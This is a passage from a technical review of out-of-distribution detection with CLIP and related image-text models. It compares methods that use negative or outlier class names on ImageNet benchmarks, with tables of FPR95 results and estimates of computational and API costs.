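On the usual ImageNet-1k benchmark, ANTS averages an FPR95 of 11.20%. Part of this success may come from recognising the kind of picture in a test set rather than unfamiliar classes. ANTS accepts only 20.21% of the Places pictures, so if almost 60% of them overlap with ImageNet's classes, it rejects at least about two thirds of the overlapping ones. A detector that has stored many scene photographs as outliers could easily reject these pictures.

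The choice of ID classes also depends on how often each class appears. ImageNet's test images are spread evenly over its classes, so an unusually high count for one class probably includes outliers. But a wildlife camera might photograph mostly deer. "Deer" would top the list whatever the outliers looked like, and the language model would suggest similar animals, whose names could falsely match photos of deer, the camera's most common subject.

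### When outliers are rare

Such a method finds likely outliers, stores them and adapts to them, and all three stages work best when outliers are common. Zhang and Zhang tested AdaNeg on different mixtures of ImageNet and SUN images. The table gives FPR95, and its last column shows the results with AdaGap, an addition that estimates the mixture during testing and adjusts the cut-offs for storing images.

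| ID images : OOD images | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with AdaGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 100 | 22.42% | 21.00% | 20.50% |
| 1 : 10 | 21.11% | 12.49% | 12.22% |
| 1 : 1 | 20.99% | 9.81% | 9.73% |
| 10 : 1 | 20.92% | 15.61% | 12.98% |
| 100 : 1 | 21.48% | 20.71% | 15.61% |
| 1,000 : 1 | 23.69% | 26.28% | 18.43% |

AdaNeg more than halves the error when ID images and outliers are equally common, but increases it when there is one outlier per thousand ID images. Zhang and Zhang traced the increase to misclassified images in the memory. The mixture with few outliers has 1.28 million ID images and about 1,280 outliers. If 0.5% of the ID images scored below 0.25, 6,400 of them would qualify for storage as outliers, five times the number of real ones. AdaGap largely solves this, at least for SUN.

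ANTS could have the same difficulty because it always keeps half of its suspicious images. If 5% of ID images score below 0.9 and one image in a thousand is an outlier, there are about 50 suspicious ID images for each outlier. ANTS keeps the lower-scoring half, so the language model is given about 25 images to describe as outliers, and at most one of them is an outlier.

### Whether early mistakes reinforce themselves

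A wrongly stored image can harm the scores of later images. If the detector uses those scores to choose what to store, it can then store more images wrongly. AdaNeg and ANTS both choose images with NegLabel's original score, which uses a fixed word list, so earlier mistakes cannot affect which images they store next.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose CoEvo, a method without this safeguard, in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*. CoEvo stores images much as AdaNeg does, but also adds words to the negative list. It adds the five unused corpus words that best match the image after a confident OOD decision, or the five that match worst after a confident ID decision. It then scores the image again with the updated labels and keeps them for later images.

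This can make a mistake persist. If CoEvo misclassifies a daisy as an outlier, it may add "african daisy" to the list, a phrase that fits the picture better than "daisy". The picture's second score will then be even lower. Later daisies will also score lower, so the detector becomes more likely to store them as outliers too.

Tang and colleagues try to prevent this by ignoring uncertain images and never changing the ID labels. They separate likely ID images from likely outliers with a threshold that splits recent scores into two groups with as little variation as possible within each. The threshold adapts to new conditions, but it produces two groups even if every recent image is ID, so the detector depends on its margin for uncertain images to avoid storing misclassified images.

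On the benchmark, the benefits outweighed the risk. CoEvo reduced average FPR95 to 10.22%, compared with 24.97% in the same paper's run of NegLabel. The average was 21.77% when CoEvo added words without storing images and 17.41% when it stored images without adding words, so adding words alone helped less.

Tang and colleagues also varied the mixture of ImageNet and SUN pictures. With equal numbers, FPR95 was 5.27% for CoEvo, 8.01% for AdaNeg and 21.55% for NegLabel. When one kind was a hundred times as common as the other, CoEvo's lead over NegLabel shrank to five or six points. AdaNeg did worse than NegLabel in one of these two cases, 28% against 23%. The paper labels this case as having 100 ID images and 10,000 outliers, but every result there is a whole percentage, which is more likely with 100 outliers. If the labels are reversed, the result agrees with Zhang and Zhang's finding that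 AdaNeg does worse when outliers are rare.

### The order of the images and the first decisions

AdaNeg starts with an empty memory, so it scores the earliest images almost exactly as NegLabel would. Its scores then shift as the memory fills. A threshold set during the first hour may therefore accept a different share of ID images by the end of the day. FPR95 does not reflect this problem because researchers calculate the threshold afterwards from all the scores.

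Zhang and Zhang also start with an empty memory for each OOD dataset, so the detector adapts to plants and textures separately and carries no plant pictures into the texture test. Zhu and colleagues tested ANTS on a switch between near OOD images (NINCO) and far OOD images (Textures), and report strong performance whichever came first. This suggests that ANTS can handle a change in the kind of outlier, but the test doesn't cover a long run of ID images before the first outlier.

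They also replaced NegLabel, the first detector, with MCM and with a simple filter based on cosine distance. ANTS still outperformed the previous best method, so it can work despite some unreliable first decisions. There must be a limit to this, because the descriptions worked so badly when ANTS did not select likely outliers at all.

*TINS* (2026) averages the embeddings of a few labelled training images from each ID class and uses these averages to select WordNet words. This avoids learning the ID classes from the detector's own predictions, but someone must collect and label the images.

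Besides chance mistakes, these methods risk deliberate interference, because none of their update rules checks who supplied an image. Someone who can submit many images could try to fill the memory with misleading ones. CoEvo looks more exposed than AdaNeg or ANTS because a planted image can change both its word list and its later decisions about what to store. With AdaNeg and ANTS, every planted image would have to pass the same fixed test.

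## How much do the methods gain, and on which images do they fail?

On the ImageNet-1k benchmark, outlier names lower the share of OOD images that CLIP accepts from over 40% to about 25%, or to under 20% with better word lists. Methods that also learn from the test images lower it to about 10%. The table gives average FPR95 over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures with CLIP ViT-B/16. The third column shows which figures come from a competitor's paper.

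| Method | Added to CLIP and the ID labels | Source of the figure | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | nothing | its own paper | 42.74% |
| MCM | nothing | NegLabel paper (competitor) | 43.93% |
| NPOS | fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs | NegLabel paper (competitor) | 37.93% |
| CLIPN | a second text encoder | NegLabel paper (competitor) | 31.10% |
| CLIPN | a second text encoder | EOE paper (competitor) | 30.39% |
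| EOE | 500 names from GPT-3.5 | its own paper | 30.09% |
| NegLabel | 10,000 mined words | its own paper | 25.40% |
| NegLabel | 10,000 mined words | CoEvo paper (competitor) | 24.97% |
| Debiased mining (2026) | 12,000 words from dense regions | its own paper | 22.37% |
| AdaNeg (2024) | mined words, stored test images | its own paper | 18.92% |
| CSP (2024) | mined nouns and adjective phrases | its own paper | 17.51% |
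| ANTS (2025) | labels written from test images | its own paper | 11.20% |
| CoEvo (2026) | mined words, stored test images | its own paper | 10.22% |

AdaNeg, ANTS and CoEvo learn from the test stream, so their results depend on how many outliers it contains. Among the methods here that score each image independently, CSP has the lowest FPR95. Ranking these methods by AUROC gives nearly the same order as FPR95, with MCM at 90.8%, EOE at 92.96%, CLIPN at 93.10%, NegLabel at 94.21% and CSP at 95.76%.

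Using outlier class names can also work better than training on photographs. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the last two blocks of CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet and tried eight detectors on the result. The best was NPOS, which trains with artificial outliers, but its FPR95 was still 12.5 points higher than that of NegLabel, which used no ImageNet photographs.

### How large a gap has to be

The same detector often gets different scores in different papers. The next table compares FPR95 figures from the NegLabel and EOE papers.

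| Detector and test | NegLabel paper | EOE paper |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, ImageNet-1k average | 43.93% | 42.77% |
| CLIPN, ImageNet-1k average | 31.10% | 30.39% |
| CLIPN, iNaturalist | 23.94% | 19.13% |
| CLIPN, Textures | 40.83% | 44.60% |
| Maximum softmax, fine-tuned CLIP | 69.61% | 59.89% |
| MCM, ImageNet-20 as ID, ImageNet-10 as OOD | 13.04% | 17.40% |

EOE leads CLIPN by an average of 0.30 points, less than half the difference between the two CLIPN figures. The two methods are therefore better described as tied on this benchmark, though Cao and colleagues present EOE as better. On the last test in the table, EOE's FPR95 is 13.93%, which is better than MCM's result in the same paper but worse than MCM's in the NegLabel paper.

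Chance explains little of the difference between the two papers' figures on the large test sets. With 10,000 OOD images and an FPR95 near 20%, the standard error from the choice of OOD images is about 0.4 points, so the 4.8-point gap for CLIPN on iNaturalist must come from a difference in setup. The figures for the fine-tuned models differ by ten points, probably because the two papers used different fine-tuning.

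Chance affects the results more when the test sets are small. The EOE paper's results for ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are consistent with test sets of 500 and 1,000 images, or 50 per class. With ImageNet-10 as ID, EOE lowers FPR95 from 5.00% to 4.20%, which means it rejects eight more of the 1,000 OOD images.

The choice of metric can also hide a large gap. Cao and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of ID images in the test. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images outnumber each OOD set by at least five to one, so even random scores would reach about 83%. EOE averages 98.68%, MCM 98.17%, and CLIP's raw highest cosine 96.78%, although the raw cosine accepts 69.08% of the OOD images.

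### Plants, scenes and surfaces

The gains behind these averages differ greatly between the four OOD sets. The next table shows how much of MCM's FPR95 each method removes. The MCM baseline comes from the EOE paper for EOE and from the NegLabel paper for the other methods.

| OOD set | NegLabel | CSP | EOE | CLIPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94% | 95% | 60% | 26% |
| SUN | 47% | 64% | 46% | 33% |
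| Places | 23% | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| Textures | 26% | 56% | 1% | 30% |

NegLabel's FPR95 is 1.91% on iNaturalist but 43.56% on Textures. Jiang and colleagues attribute the good iNaturalist result to the subject matter. ImageNet has many animal and food classes, and iNaturalist's plants differ from all of them, so words far from the ID labels can include many that fit a plant.

Scenes are harder because they contain several things at once. Jiang and colleagues point out that SUN and Places pictures often show things other than the labelled scene. A photograph labelled as a harbour may include a boat, which can match an ID class. EOE's results reflect its list of names, many of which are for scenery.

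Because the gains are uneven across datasets, a method's average can be misleading. NegLabel's average FPR95 is 5.7 points lower than CLIPN's, but CLIPN does slightly better on Places and Textures. Without iNaturalist, the averages are nearly equal, at 33.2% for NegLabel and 33.5% for CLIPN.

Another table in the NegLabel paper swaps CLIPN's figures for Places and Textures, which would put NegLabel ahead of CLIPN on Places and ten points behind it on Textures. The order used here is probably correct, because CLIPN also did better on Places than on Textures in the run by Cao and colleagues. The average without iNaturalist is the same either way.

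### A trained "no" instead of a list of names

CLIPN's gains are more even because it does not depend on predicting what the outliers will be. It adds a second text encoder, trained on a large auxiliary set of captioned images to represent negated descriptions such as "a photo without a dog". The detector compares each image with the ordinary and negated descriptions of every ID class. An image that matches the negated descriptions better is probably OOD. For example, a close-up of cracked paint can match "without a dog" even if no list of outlier names includes cracked paint.

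The extra training also has drawbacks. With ViT-B/32, a CLIP model that divides images into larger patches, CLIPN's FPR95 on ImageNet-1k rises from 31.10% to 40.07%, while NegLabel's rises only from 25.40% to 27.92%. CLIPN can also fail on images that are easy for simpler detectors. With CIFAR-10 as ID, Cao and colleagues found that CLIPN accepted 53.28% of house-number pictures, while MCM accepted 3.98%. CLIPN did better on Textures in the same experiment, accepting 3.58% of the images while MCM accepted 16.35%.

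EOE also did poorly on house numbers. Its FPR95 was 5.78% with CIFAR-10 as ID and 68.47% with CIFAR-100, which is 1.8 and 4.0 points worse than MCM. Fort and colleagues had solved both tests almost perfectly by adding the word "number", so the names from GPT-3.5 evidently did not include a good substitute for it. On average over four OOD sets, though, EOE lowered FPR95 from 15.50% to 7.01% with CIFAR-10 and from 75.11% to 62.45% with CIFAR-100.

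Other methods learn negative prompts, which are short series of vectors fed to the text encoder in place of ordinary words. Training adjusts the vectors to separate ID from OOD images, so a learned prompt need not correspond to any word. *NegAS* lists LoCoOp, NegPrompt and LSN among these methods. They can adapt to the ID images more closely than a dictionary can, but they need ID images for training and must be retrained for each new list of classes. They are therefore alternatives to fine-tuning more than to NegLabel or EOE.

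### ID objects in the OOD images

Ansari and colleagues report that 59.5% of Places, 26.2% of SUN and 25.6% of Textures overlap with ImageNet's classes. Suppose a faultless detector accepts 95% of the images that could belong to an ImageNet class, whichever dataset they come from, and rejects all others. It would accept 56.5% of Places, 24.9% of SUN and 24.3% of Textures. If iNaturalist has no overlap, the detector's average FPR95 over the four sets would be 26.4%, slightly worse than NegLabel's 25.40%.

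The estimate is rough, since the overlap figures come from samples and a picture may count as overlapping because of a small object that a detector could reasonably ignore. But it adds to the suspicion that the newest methods reach their averages of 10% or 11% partly by rejecting scenes that contain known objects.

Not all of NegLabel's remaining errors are of this kind. Its FPR95 on Textures is 19 points above the estimate for a faultless detector, so most of CSP's improvement there is probably real.

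Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein created NINCO in 2023 to help fix the evaluation of OOD detection on ImageNet, using OOD images that contain no ImageNet objects. On NINCO, EOE lowers MCM's FPR95 from 79.40% to 73.63%, a gain less than half as large as on the older benchmark. The differences between word lists are also smaller on corrected sets. On the four that Ansari and colleagues used, CSP beat NegLabel by 0.6 points instead of 7.9.

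Adaloglou and colleagues found that NegLabel had no advantage over MCM on the six low-overlap sets they used, although they tested a much larger CLIP model and a modified version of NegLabel. The ranking of the methods is therefore more certain for the old benchmark than for OOD detection in general.

### Narrow lists and the choice of baseline

Several gains look large because MCM is a weak baseline for some tasks. Cao and colleagues paired four specialised ID lists (birds, cars, food and pets) with the usual four far OOD sets. The table gives average FPR95.

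| ID list | MCM | Raw highest cosine | CLIPN | EOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 7.10% | 0.19% | 0.17% | 0.12% |
| Cars | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Food | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.60% | 0.65% |
| Pets | 1.69% | 0.14% | 1.60% or less | 0.07% |

CLIPN's exact figure for pets is 0.87%. When birds are the in-distribution classes, the raw cosine similarity, which uses no outlier names, does nearly as well as EOE, while MCM does much worse than both.

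This happens because MCM's ranking subtracts each image's average cosine similarity with the ID labels. If all 200 labels are birds, that average is high for any picture of a bird and low for a landscape, so subtracting it removes good evidence that the landscape is out-of-distribution.

In an invented example, a bird picture has a highest cosine of 0.30 and an average of 0.24 over the bird labels, while a landscape has 0.20 and 0.14. Both exceed their average by 0.06, so MCM cannot separate them. If we add 500 outlier labels whose cosine with each picture averages 0.15, the overall average becomes 0.176 for the bird and 0.147 for the landscape, and the gaps become 0.124 and 0.053. The new labels help by giving the score a broader basis for comparison, even if none of them fits the landscape.

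The EOE experiments support this explanation. With 100 outlier names and no penalty for matching them, FPR95 on birds already fell from 7.10% to 0.33%.

The raw cosine does much worse than MCM on ImageNet-1k, so it is not a general substitute. With outlier names, one score works for both narrow and broad lists. Jiang and colleagues report that NegLabel's average FPR95 is also below 0.5% on all four specialised lists. Those rates are too low for the tests to be useful in comparing sources of names.

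### Near and fine-grained OOD

OpenOOD's near-OOD test for ImageNet-1k combines NINCO with SSB-hard, a large set of classes chosen because they resemble the ImageNet-1k classes. The figures come from the appendix of the EOE paper.

| Detector | SSB-hard FPR95 | SSB-hard AUROC | NINCO FPR95 | NINCO AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw highest cosine | 88.25% | 62.68% | 80.35% | 72.81% |
| MCM | 88.71% | 64.69% | 79.40% | 74.27% |
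| EOE | 85.99% | 66.36% | 73.63% | 76.93% |

On SSB-hard, EOE ranks a random ID image above a random OOD image only about two times in three. Its average FPR95 over the two sets is 79.81%. Mined words seem to help more, since Zhang and Zhang report 69.45% for NegLabel on OpenOOD's near OOD test, although the papers use different setups. Methods that learn from images do better still. ClusterMine, which uses unlabelled ID photographs, reaches 61.3% and ANTS reaches 60.98%, so both still accept about six in ten OOD images.

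Results are better in the smaller tests with ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. NegLabel lowers FPR95 from 13.04% to 4.60% with ImageNet-20 as ID, but only from 6.00% to 5.10% with ImageNet-10 as ID. A short, varied list has few similar classes to confuse, so these tests are a poor guide to performance on a list of 1,000 classes.

In the fine-grained tests, half the classes in a specialised dataset are ID and the other half are OOD. The next table shows FPR95 for the raw cosine and CLIPN alongside EOE.

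| Dataset | Raw highest cosine | MCM | EOE | CLIPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.89% | 83.58% | 74.74% | 73.54% |
| Cars | 72.18% | 83.99% | 76.83% | 53.33% |
| Food | 41.73% | 43.38% | 37.95% | 43.33% |
| Pets | 65.66% | 63.92% | 52.55% | 53.90% |
| Average | 64.11% | 68.72% | 60.52% | 56.05% |
| Average AUROC | 81.77% | 78.21% | 81.82% | 83.18% |

In Cao and colleagues' table, EOE improves FPR95 here by 8.20 points over MCM and by 3.59 points over the raw cosine, though they state 3.59 as the improvement over MCM. The comparison with the raw cosine is more informative. In AUROC, the 500 names improve on the raw cosine by only 0.05 points, and on cars they do worse than no names.

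CLIPN's advantage comes almost entirely from cars. A negated description of a particular car model may be easier to use than a language model's guesses at other car models, but the experiment doesn't establish this. For birds, every method accepts about three quarters of the OOD pictures.

### Sketches and damaged photographs

Jiang and colleagues replaced the ordinary ImageNet test images with four other sets of images of ImageNet classes and kept the same OOD images. The table gives the average FPR95.

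| ID images | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 43.93% | 25.40% |
| ImageNetV2: newly collected photographs | 55.61% | 29.77% |
| ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white sketches | 70.13% | 27.42% |
| ImageNet-R: cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions | 76.72% | 20.63% |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that a trained classifier gets wrong | 80.88% | 43.23% |

Sketches hardly affect NegLabel but raise MCM's FPR95 by 26 points. A sketch of a dog may match "dog" less strongly than a photograph does, which reduces its MCM score. NegLabel compares the image's match to "dog" with its match to thousands of unrelated words, and a sketch probably matches those words no better than a photograph does. The low figure for ImageNet-R is harder to interpret, because that set covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes.

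ImageNet-A is the exception because its photographs are difficult in content. With ImageNet-A as the ID dataset, NegLabel's FPR95 rises to 60.10% on Places and 64.34% on Textures. It stays at 4.09% on iNaturalist's plant images, so even difficult ID photographs rarely resemble plants.

EOE is less stable than NegLabel. With sketches as ID, its FPR95 rises from 30.09% to 42.94%, still far below MCM's 70.13%. Cao and colleagues also tested ImageNet-C, which contains artificially damaged copies of ImageNet photographs, at the mildest of its five damage levels. The table shows average FPR95 for some of the damage types.

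| Damage to the ID images | MCM | Raw highest cosine | EOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.77% | 69.08% | 30.09% |
| Brightness | 52.34% | 74.31% | 35.37% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.30% | 79.19% | 45.59% |
| Fog | 77.05% | 70.96% | 53.56% |
| Snow | 81.31% | 82.34% | 66.26% |
| Zoom blur | 93.25% | 62.90% | 69.57% |

Mild snow or zoom blur more than doubles EOE's FPR95. A threshold chosen on clear photographs would therefore reject many ID images taken in bad weather or with a moving camera.

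Cao and colleagues conclude that EOE outperforms the other methods on damaged images, but the raw cosine beats it on zoom blur. The raw cosine even does better when the ID images are blurred than when they are sharp. Blurring cannot make the objects easier to recognise, but if the OOD images stayed sharp, as the setup suggests, it may have raised all of an ID image's cosines. A real camera would blur the OOD images too, and this advantage would disappear.

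Misleading backgrounds are another difficulty. In the WaterBirds dataset, birds appear against land or water, and the OOD images in this type of test show similar backgrounds without the birds. Jiang and colleagues reproduced one such test, in which NegLabel had an FPR95 of 9.50% and MCM had 14.45%.

These tests all use everyday subjects. In Zhang and Zhang's medical test, with chest X-rays as ID and CT scans as OOD, the AUROC before AdaNeg's adaptation was only 63.53%. Jiang and colleagues did not test satellite images or images that an attacker has altered to deceive the detector. ImageNet-A does not cover such attacks, because its photographs are unaltered.

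### Other image-text models

NegLabel works with several image-text models, but its results vary more in FPR95 than in AUROC. Jiang and colleagues kept all settings the same.

| Model | SUN | Places | Textures | Average with iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet50 | 26.51% | 42.60% | 50.80% | 30.70% |
| CLIP ResNet50x16 | 29.11% | 48.14% | 38.74% | 29.50% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
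| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 22.33% | 32.22% | 42.92% | 24.81% |
| AltCLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.44% | 30.11% | 41.81% | 23.63% |
| GroupViT | 35.12% | 41.63% | 47.06% | 33.10% |
| ALIGN | 43.18% | 61.01% | 49.89% | 39.66% |

A larger model does not help on every OOD set. ResNet50x16 is the best of these models on Textures, but it is worse than the smaller ResNet50 on both sets of scenes. Moving from ViT-B/16 to the much larger ViT-L/14 lowers NegLabel's average by only 0.6 points.

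MCM gains more than NegLabel from the larger model. In the paper by Ming and colleagues, MCM's FPR95 falls from 42.74% to 38.17%, so NegLabel's lead shrinks from 17.3 to 13.4 points. This and the result of Adaloglou and colleagues for the still larger ViT-H suggest that stronger models may need mined names less. The evidence is weak because the ViT-H test also changed the OOD sets and NegLabel's settings.

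EOE's advantage also depends on the model. With GroupViT, EOE's FPR95 on ImageNet-1k is 23.22 points lower than MCM's, almost twice the gap with CLIP ViT-B/16.

### Finding unfamiliar objects within a scene

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels each one, so OOD detection has to score every box. *NegAS* applies outlier names to two detectors that accept text labels, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO. It trains on labelled ID images, so it is not zero-shot.

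GPT-4o first generates over 200 names of things that look like the ID objects. A filter keeps the names that match the average CLIP image embedding of an ID class. From these, the method selects the 20 least similar in meaning to the ID labels. For example, it discards "school bus" and "sofa" because they are too close to ID classes.

The names then serve two purposes. During training, they direct the model's attention to parts of the background that may contain unfamiliar objects. YOLO-World normally strengthens the image features that match an ID label. *NegAS* adds a second branch that strengthens features matching an outlier label, and teaches the model not to assign an ID class to anything in the background. The detector's own weights stay fixed, and training changes only three learned prompt vectors. In use, the second branch is gone and the names contribute only to the score:

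S(box) = highest ID probability − highest outlier probability

YOLO-World gives each label an independent probability between 0 and 1, so the probabilities need not sum to one. The score resembles EOE's with a full penalty, but without the softmax. The table shows FPR95 with the 20 PASCAL VOC classes as ID and objects from two other collections as OOD.

| Detector and score | MS-COCO | OpenImages |
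|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | 21.3% | 48.8% |
| YOLO-World with MCM | 32.3% | 56.3% |
| YOLO-World with NegLabel's score | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| YOLO-World with the *NegAS* score | 13.5% | 38.8% |
| YOLO-World with learned prompts | 13.9% | 47.0% |
| YOLO-World with full *NegAS* | 9.9% | 23.3% |
| Grounding DINO | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Grounding DINO with full *NegAS* | 7.2% | 24.3% |

MCM makes YOLO-World worse, and NegLabel's score helps only slightly. Both rely on a softmax, which suits CLIP's choice of one label from many better than YOLO-World's separate decision on each label. The NegAS score helps even without training.

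Learned prompts alone are less dependable. They help on VOC, but when the ten road-scene classes of BDD100K are ID, they raise FPR95 from 40.4% to 47.0% on MS-COCO and from 8.2% to 15.1% on OpenImages. Full *NegAS* lowers FPR95 to 20.9% on MS-COCO and 3.6% on OpenImages.

The low FPR95 of 23.3% on OpenImages with VOC may be partly due to a lucky choice of settings. It was obtained with 20 names and the default amount of random noise added to the name embeddings during training. With 10 names, FPR95 is 40.6%, and with 30 it is 38.2%. Changing the noise also raises it, to 33.4% with none, 36.0% with a little and 41.9% with twice the default. FPR95 would be unlikely to rise by ten points or more after each of these changes if the method were robust.

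The same doubt applies to the comparison between names from a language model and words from a corpus. On OpenImages, the language model leads by 19 points with 20 names (23.3% against 42.4%), but by two to five points with 10 or 30 names. On MS-COCO with 30 names, the corpus is better (12.0% against 15.5%).

Detectors that use no text labels at test time remain competitive on OpenImages. SyncOOD, which gets outlier names from a language model and edits pictures of those objects into its training images, has an FPR95 of 13.3% there. But its FPR95 on MS-COCO is 36.4%, nearly four times that of *NegAS* with YOLO-World.

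## What does each source of names cost, and how does it scale?

Outlier names take time or money when someone builds the list, when the detector scores an image, and when the ID classes change and the list needs rebuilding. A word list takes a few minutes to prepare and adds almost nothing per image, while a text generator has to run again for every image but needs hardly any changes for a new set of classes.

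Run-time measurements are scarce. Jiang and colleagues timed NegLabel, but Esmaeilpour and colleagues don't report run times for ZOC, and Ansari and colleagues don't report them for NegRefine. Most comparisons therefore rely on counting the multiplications and additions that each method needs.

One pass of CLIP's image encoder is a convenient unit of compute, because ZOC, NegLabel and EOE all run one per image. ViT-B/16 divides an image into 14 × 14 patches and processes them in 12 layers of width 768, which takes about 35 billion operations. The text encoder has 12 layers of width 512 and pads every text to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). It takes about 6 billion operations per text, roughly a sixth of an image pass. Esmaeilpour and colleagues give the text encoder's width as 768, which would about double the operations per text.

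### Word lists

Jiang and colleagues ran NegLabel on one NVIDIA RTX 3090 Ti graphics card. They report that mining WordNet usually takes a few minutes and that detection with 10,000 negative labels takes about 1 ms per image. They add that the extra work usually lengthens the network's forward pass by less than 1%.

Comparing an image with the negative labels takes about 2MD extra operations, where M is the number of negative labels and D is the length of an embedding. With 10,000 labels and 512 numbers per embedding, that is 10.2 million operations, or 0.03% of the computation needed to encode an image. The stored vectors take 20 MB at four bytes per number. Even 50,000 labels would need only 51 million operations and 102 MB, so there is no computational reason to prefer a short list.

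The reported times are hard to reconcile if the 1 ms covers only the comparisons with negative labels. The forward pass would then have to take more than 100 ms, but the card could finish an image pass in under 1 ms at its peak speed of about 40 trillion operations per second. The 1 ms probably also includes the image encoder or fixed software delays, but Jiang and colleagues do not say.

Most of the setup work goes into encoding the candidate pool. For 79,000 words, this takes about 470 trillion operations, equal to 13,500 image passes. The embeddings do not depend on the ID classes, so the user can store them in 162 MB and reuse them. For a new set of 1,000 ID classes, encoding the class names takes about 6 trillion operations and comparing them with the pool takes 0.08 trillion, which together is little more than 1% of the original work.

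The threshold is harder to replace. New ID classes change the score of every image, whatever the source of the outlier names, so the old threshold may accept too many images or too few. Resetting it properly requires ID images, which a strict zero-shot user does not have.

Jiang and colleagues also compare NegLabel's computation with that of CLIPN, which adds a second text encoder for negated descriptions. They describe NegLabel's computation as slightly heavier, but negligible next to CLIP's own. This is plausible, since NegLabel compares each ImageNet-1k image with 11,000 texts, while CLIPN needs only an ordinary and a negated description for each class. However, CLIPN requires training its extra encoder first.

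### A generator for every image

ZOC needs a trained text decoder before it can process any images. The decoder only has to be trained once, because it works for any list of ID classes. Using a ready-made captioner avoids this training. Ansari and colleagues used BLIP when they ran ZOC on ImageNet-1k, and Jiang and colleagues used LLaVA.

Most of the computation happens for each image. ZOC keeps 35 words for each position in the description, and Esmaeilpour and colleagues do not give the description's maximum length. A description with 20 positions would produce up to 700 words before ZOC removes duplicates. Encoding all 700 would take 4.2 trillion operations, about as many as 120 passes through an image encoder that uses 196 patches. ZOC's own image encoder uses 49 patches and needs about a quarter of the computation, so the gap between text and image encoding would be even larger in the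 original system.

At this rate, ZOC would encode as many texts for 113 images as NegLabel does for its entire pool. ZOC would need up to 60 million text encodings for the ImageNet-1k benchmark, which has about 85,600 test images, including the OOD sets.

Nearly all of this work is avoidable. The printed algorithm calls the text encoder for every label of every image, including the ID labels, which never change. The generated words also come from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Encoding the whole vocabulary once would take as much work as the printed algorithm does for 43 images, and the embeddings would fit in 61 MB. Each image would then need only 700 quick comparisons with stored embeddings.

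The decoder still has to run for every image. If the software keeps its intermediate results, a network the size of BERT-large needs roughly 0.8 billion operations per word, or 15 billion for 20 words, which is less than half an image pass. If the software recomputes the earlier words at each step, the total rises to about 150 billion, or more than four image passes. The decoder also has to produce the words one after another, so it will probably take longer than the operation count suggests.

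With a stored vocabulary, ZOC could run at a reasonable speed. This would not work as well with a captioner that writes whole phrases, because the number of possible phrases is practically unlimited.

ZOC is the easiest of these methods to adapt to new ID classes. The user encodes the new class names and leaves the decoder and the stored vocabulary as they are.

### A language model used once

EOE uses a language model once per list of ID classes. The detector then runs without the language model and compares each image with only a few hundred or a few thousand extra names. For 500 names, this adds about 0.5 million operations per image and 1 MB of stored vectors.

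The near prompt handles one class at a time, so ImageNet-1k would require 1,000 queries. The far prompt needs only one query, but that query has to contain all 1,000 class names. The estimates below assume five tokens per name, and 200 input tokens and 40 output tokens per near query. Prices vary between language models and change often, so the last column assumes round prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

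| Prompt, for 1,000 ID classes | Queries | Input tokens | Output tokens | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, 500 names | 1 | 5,300 | 2,500 | $0.04 |
| Near, three names per class | 1,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 | $0.80 |

*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* used three separate runs for each ID dataset, which would bring the totals to about $0.11 and $2.40. A model that reasons before it answers would cost more, because providers usually bill reasoning tokens as output. With 1,000 reasoning tokens per query, one run of the near prompt would cost about $11 instead of $0.80. Even so, the price is small for a list that can be reused for any number of images.

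A short list is also easier to check. Someone could read 500 names in a few minutes and delete "colorful hot air balloons" if "balloon" is an ID class. At the same pace, 10,000 mined words would take an hour or two.

When the ID classes change, the near prompt needs one query for each new class. The user must also compare the new classes with the old outlier names. For example, if "zebra" becomes an ID class, the user must remove it from the list that GPT-3.5 produced for "horse". The far and fine-grained prompts contain the whole ID list, so the user would normally run them again.

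### Hosted models and reproducibility

A company that hosts a language model can change or withdraw it, and even the same model may not return the same list of names twice. Cao and colleagues set the temperature of GPT-3.5-turbo-16k to 0, which makes the model choose the most likely next token each time, but they still averaged three runs to reduce the effect of randomness. (This temperature is separate from the one in CLIP's softmax.)

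Saving the list solves this problem for an existing detector, because EOE needs only the names once it is running. Cao and colleagues also published their code and generated names, so other researchers can repeat the published tests without GPT-3.5. A new set of ID classes still needs a new query. If the original model is no longer available, any difference in the results could come from the new classes or from the replacement model.

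A newer model may also have an unfair advantage on old benchmarks, because its training data is more likely to include papers that list the OOD classes.

An open model avoids most of these difficulties, since the user can keep a copy of its weights. It also keeps the class names private, which could matter to a company whose ID labels name unreleased products. WordNet has the same advantages and needs much less computation.

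### Language-model filtering

NegRefine uses a language model to remove proper names and subtypes of ID classes from a mined list. Ansari and colleagues report removing 1,749 proper names, or 20.6% of the list, so it must have started with about 8,490 labels. The filter makes one proper-noun query per label and up to ten subtype queries for each label that remains, for a total of between 73,000 and 76,000 queries. EOE needs far fewer for the same 1,000 classes.

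At 40 tokens each, the queries total about 3 million tokens, which would cost around $7 at the prices assumed for EOE. Ansari and colleagues instead ran an open 14-billion-parameter model on their own hardware. A model of that size needs about 28 billion operations per token, so the whole filter would take at least 35 minutes at the peak speed of an RTX 3090 Ti, and probably much longer in practice. Using one of the 7-billion-parameter models would halve the computation with almost no effect on the results.

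Whether a word is a proper noun does not depend on the ID classes, so the user can keep those answers when the classes change. But these answers cover only about a ninth of the queries. The user has to rerun the subtype queries, at least for the labels whose ten closest ID classes have changed.

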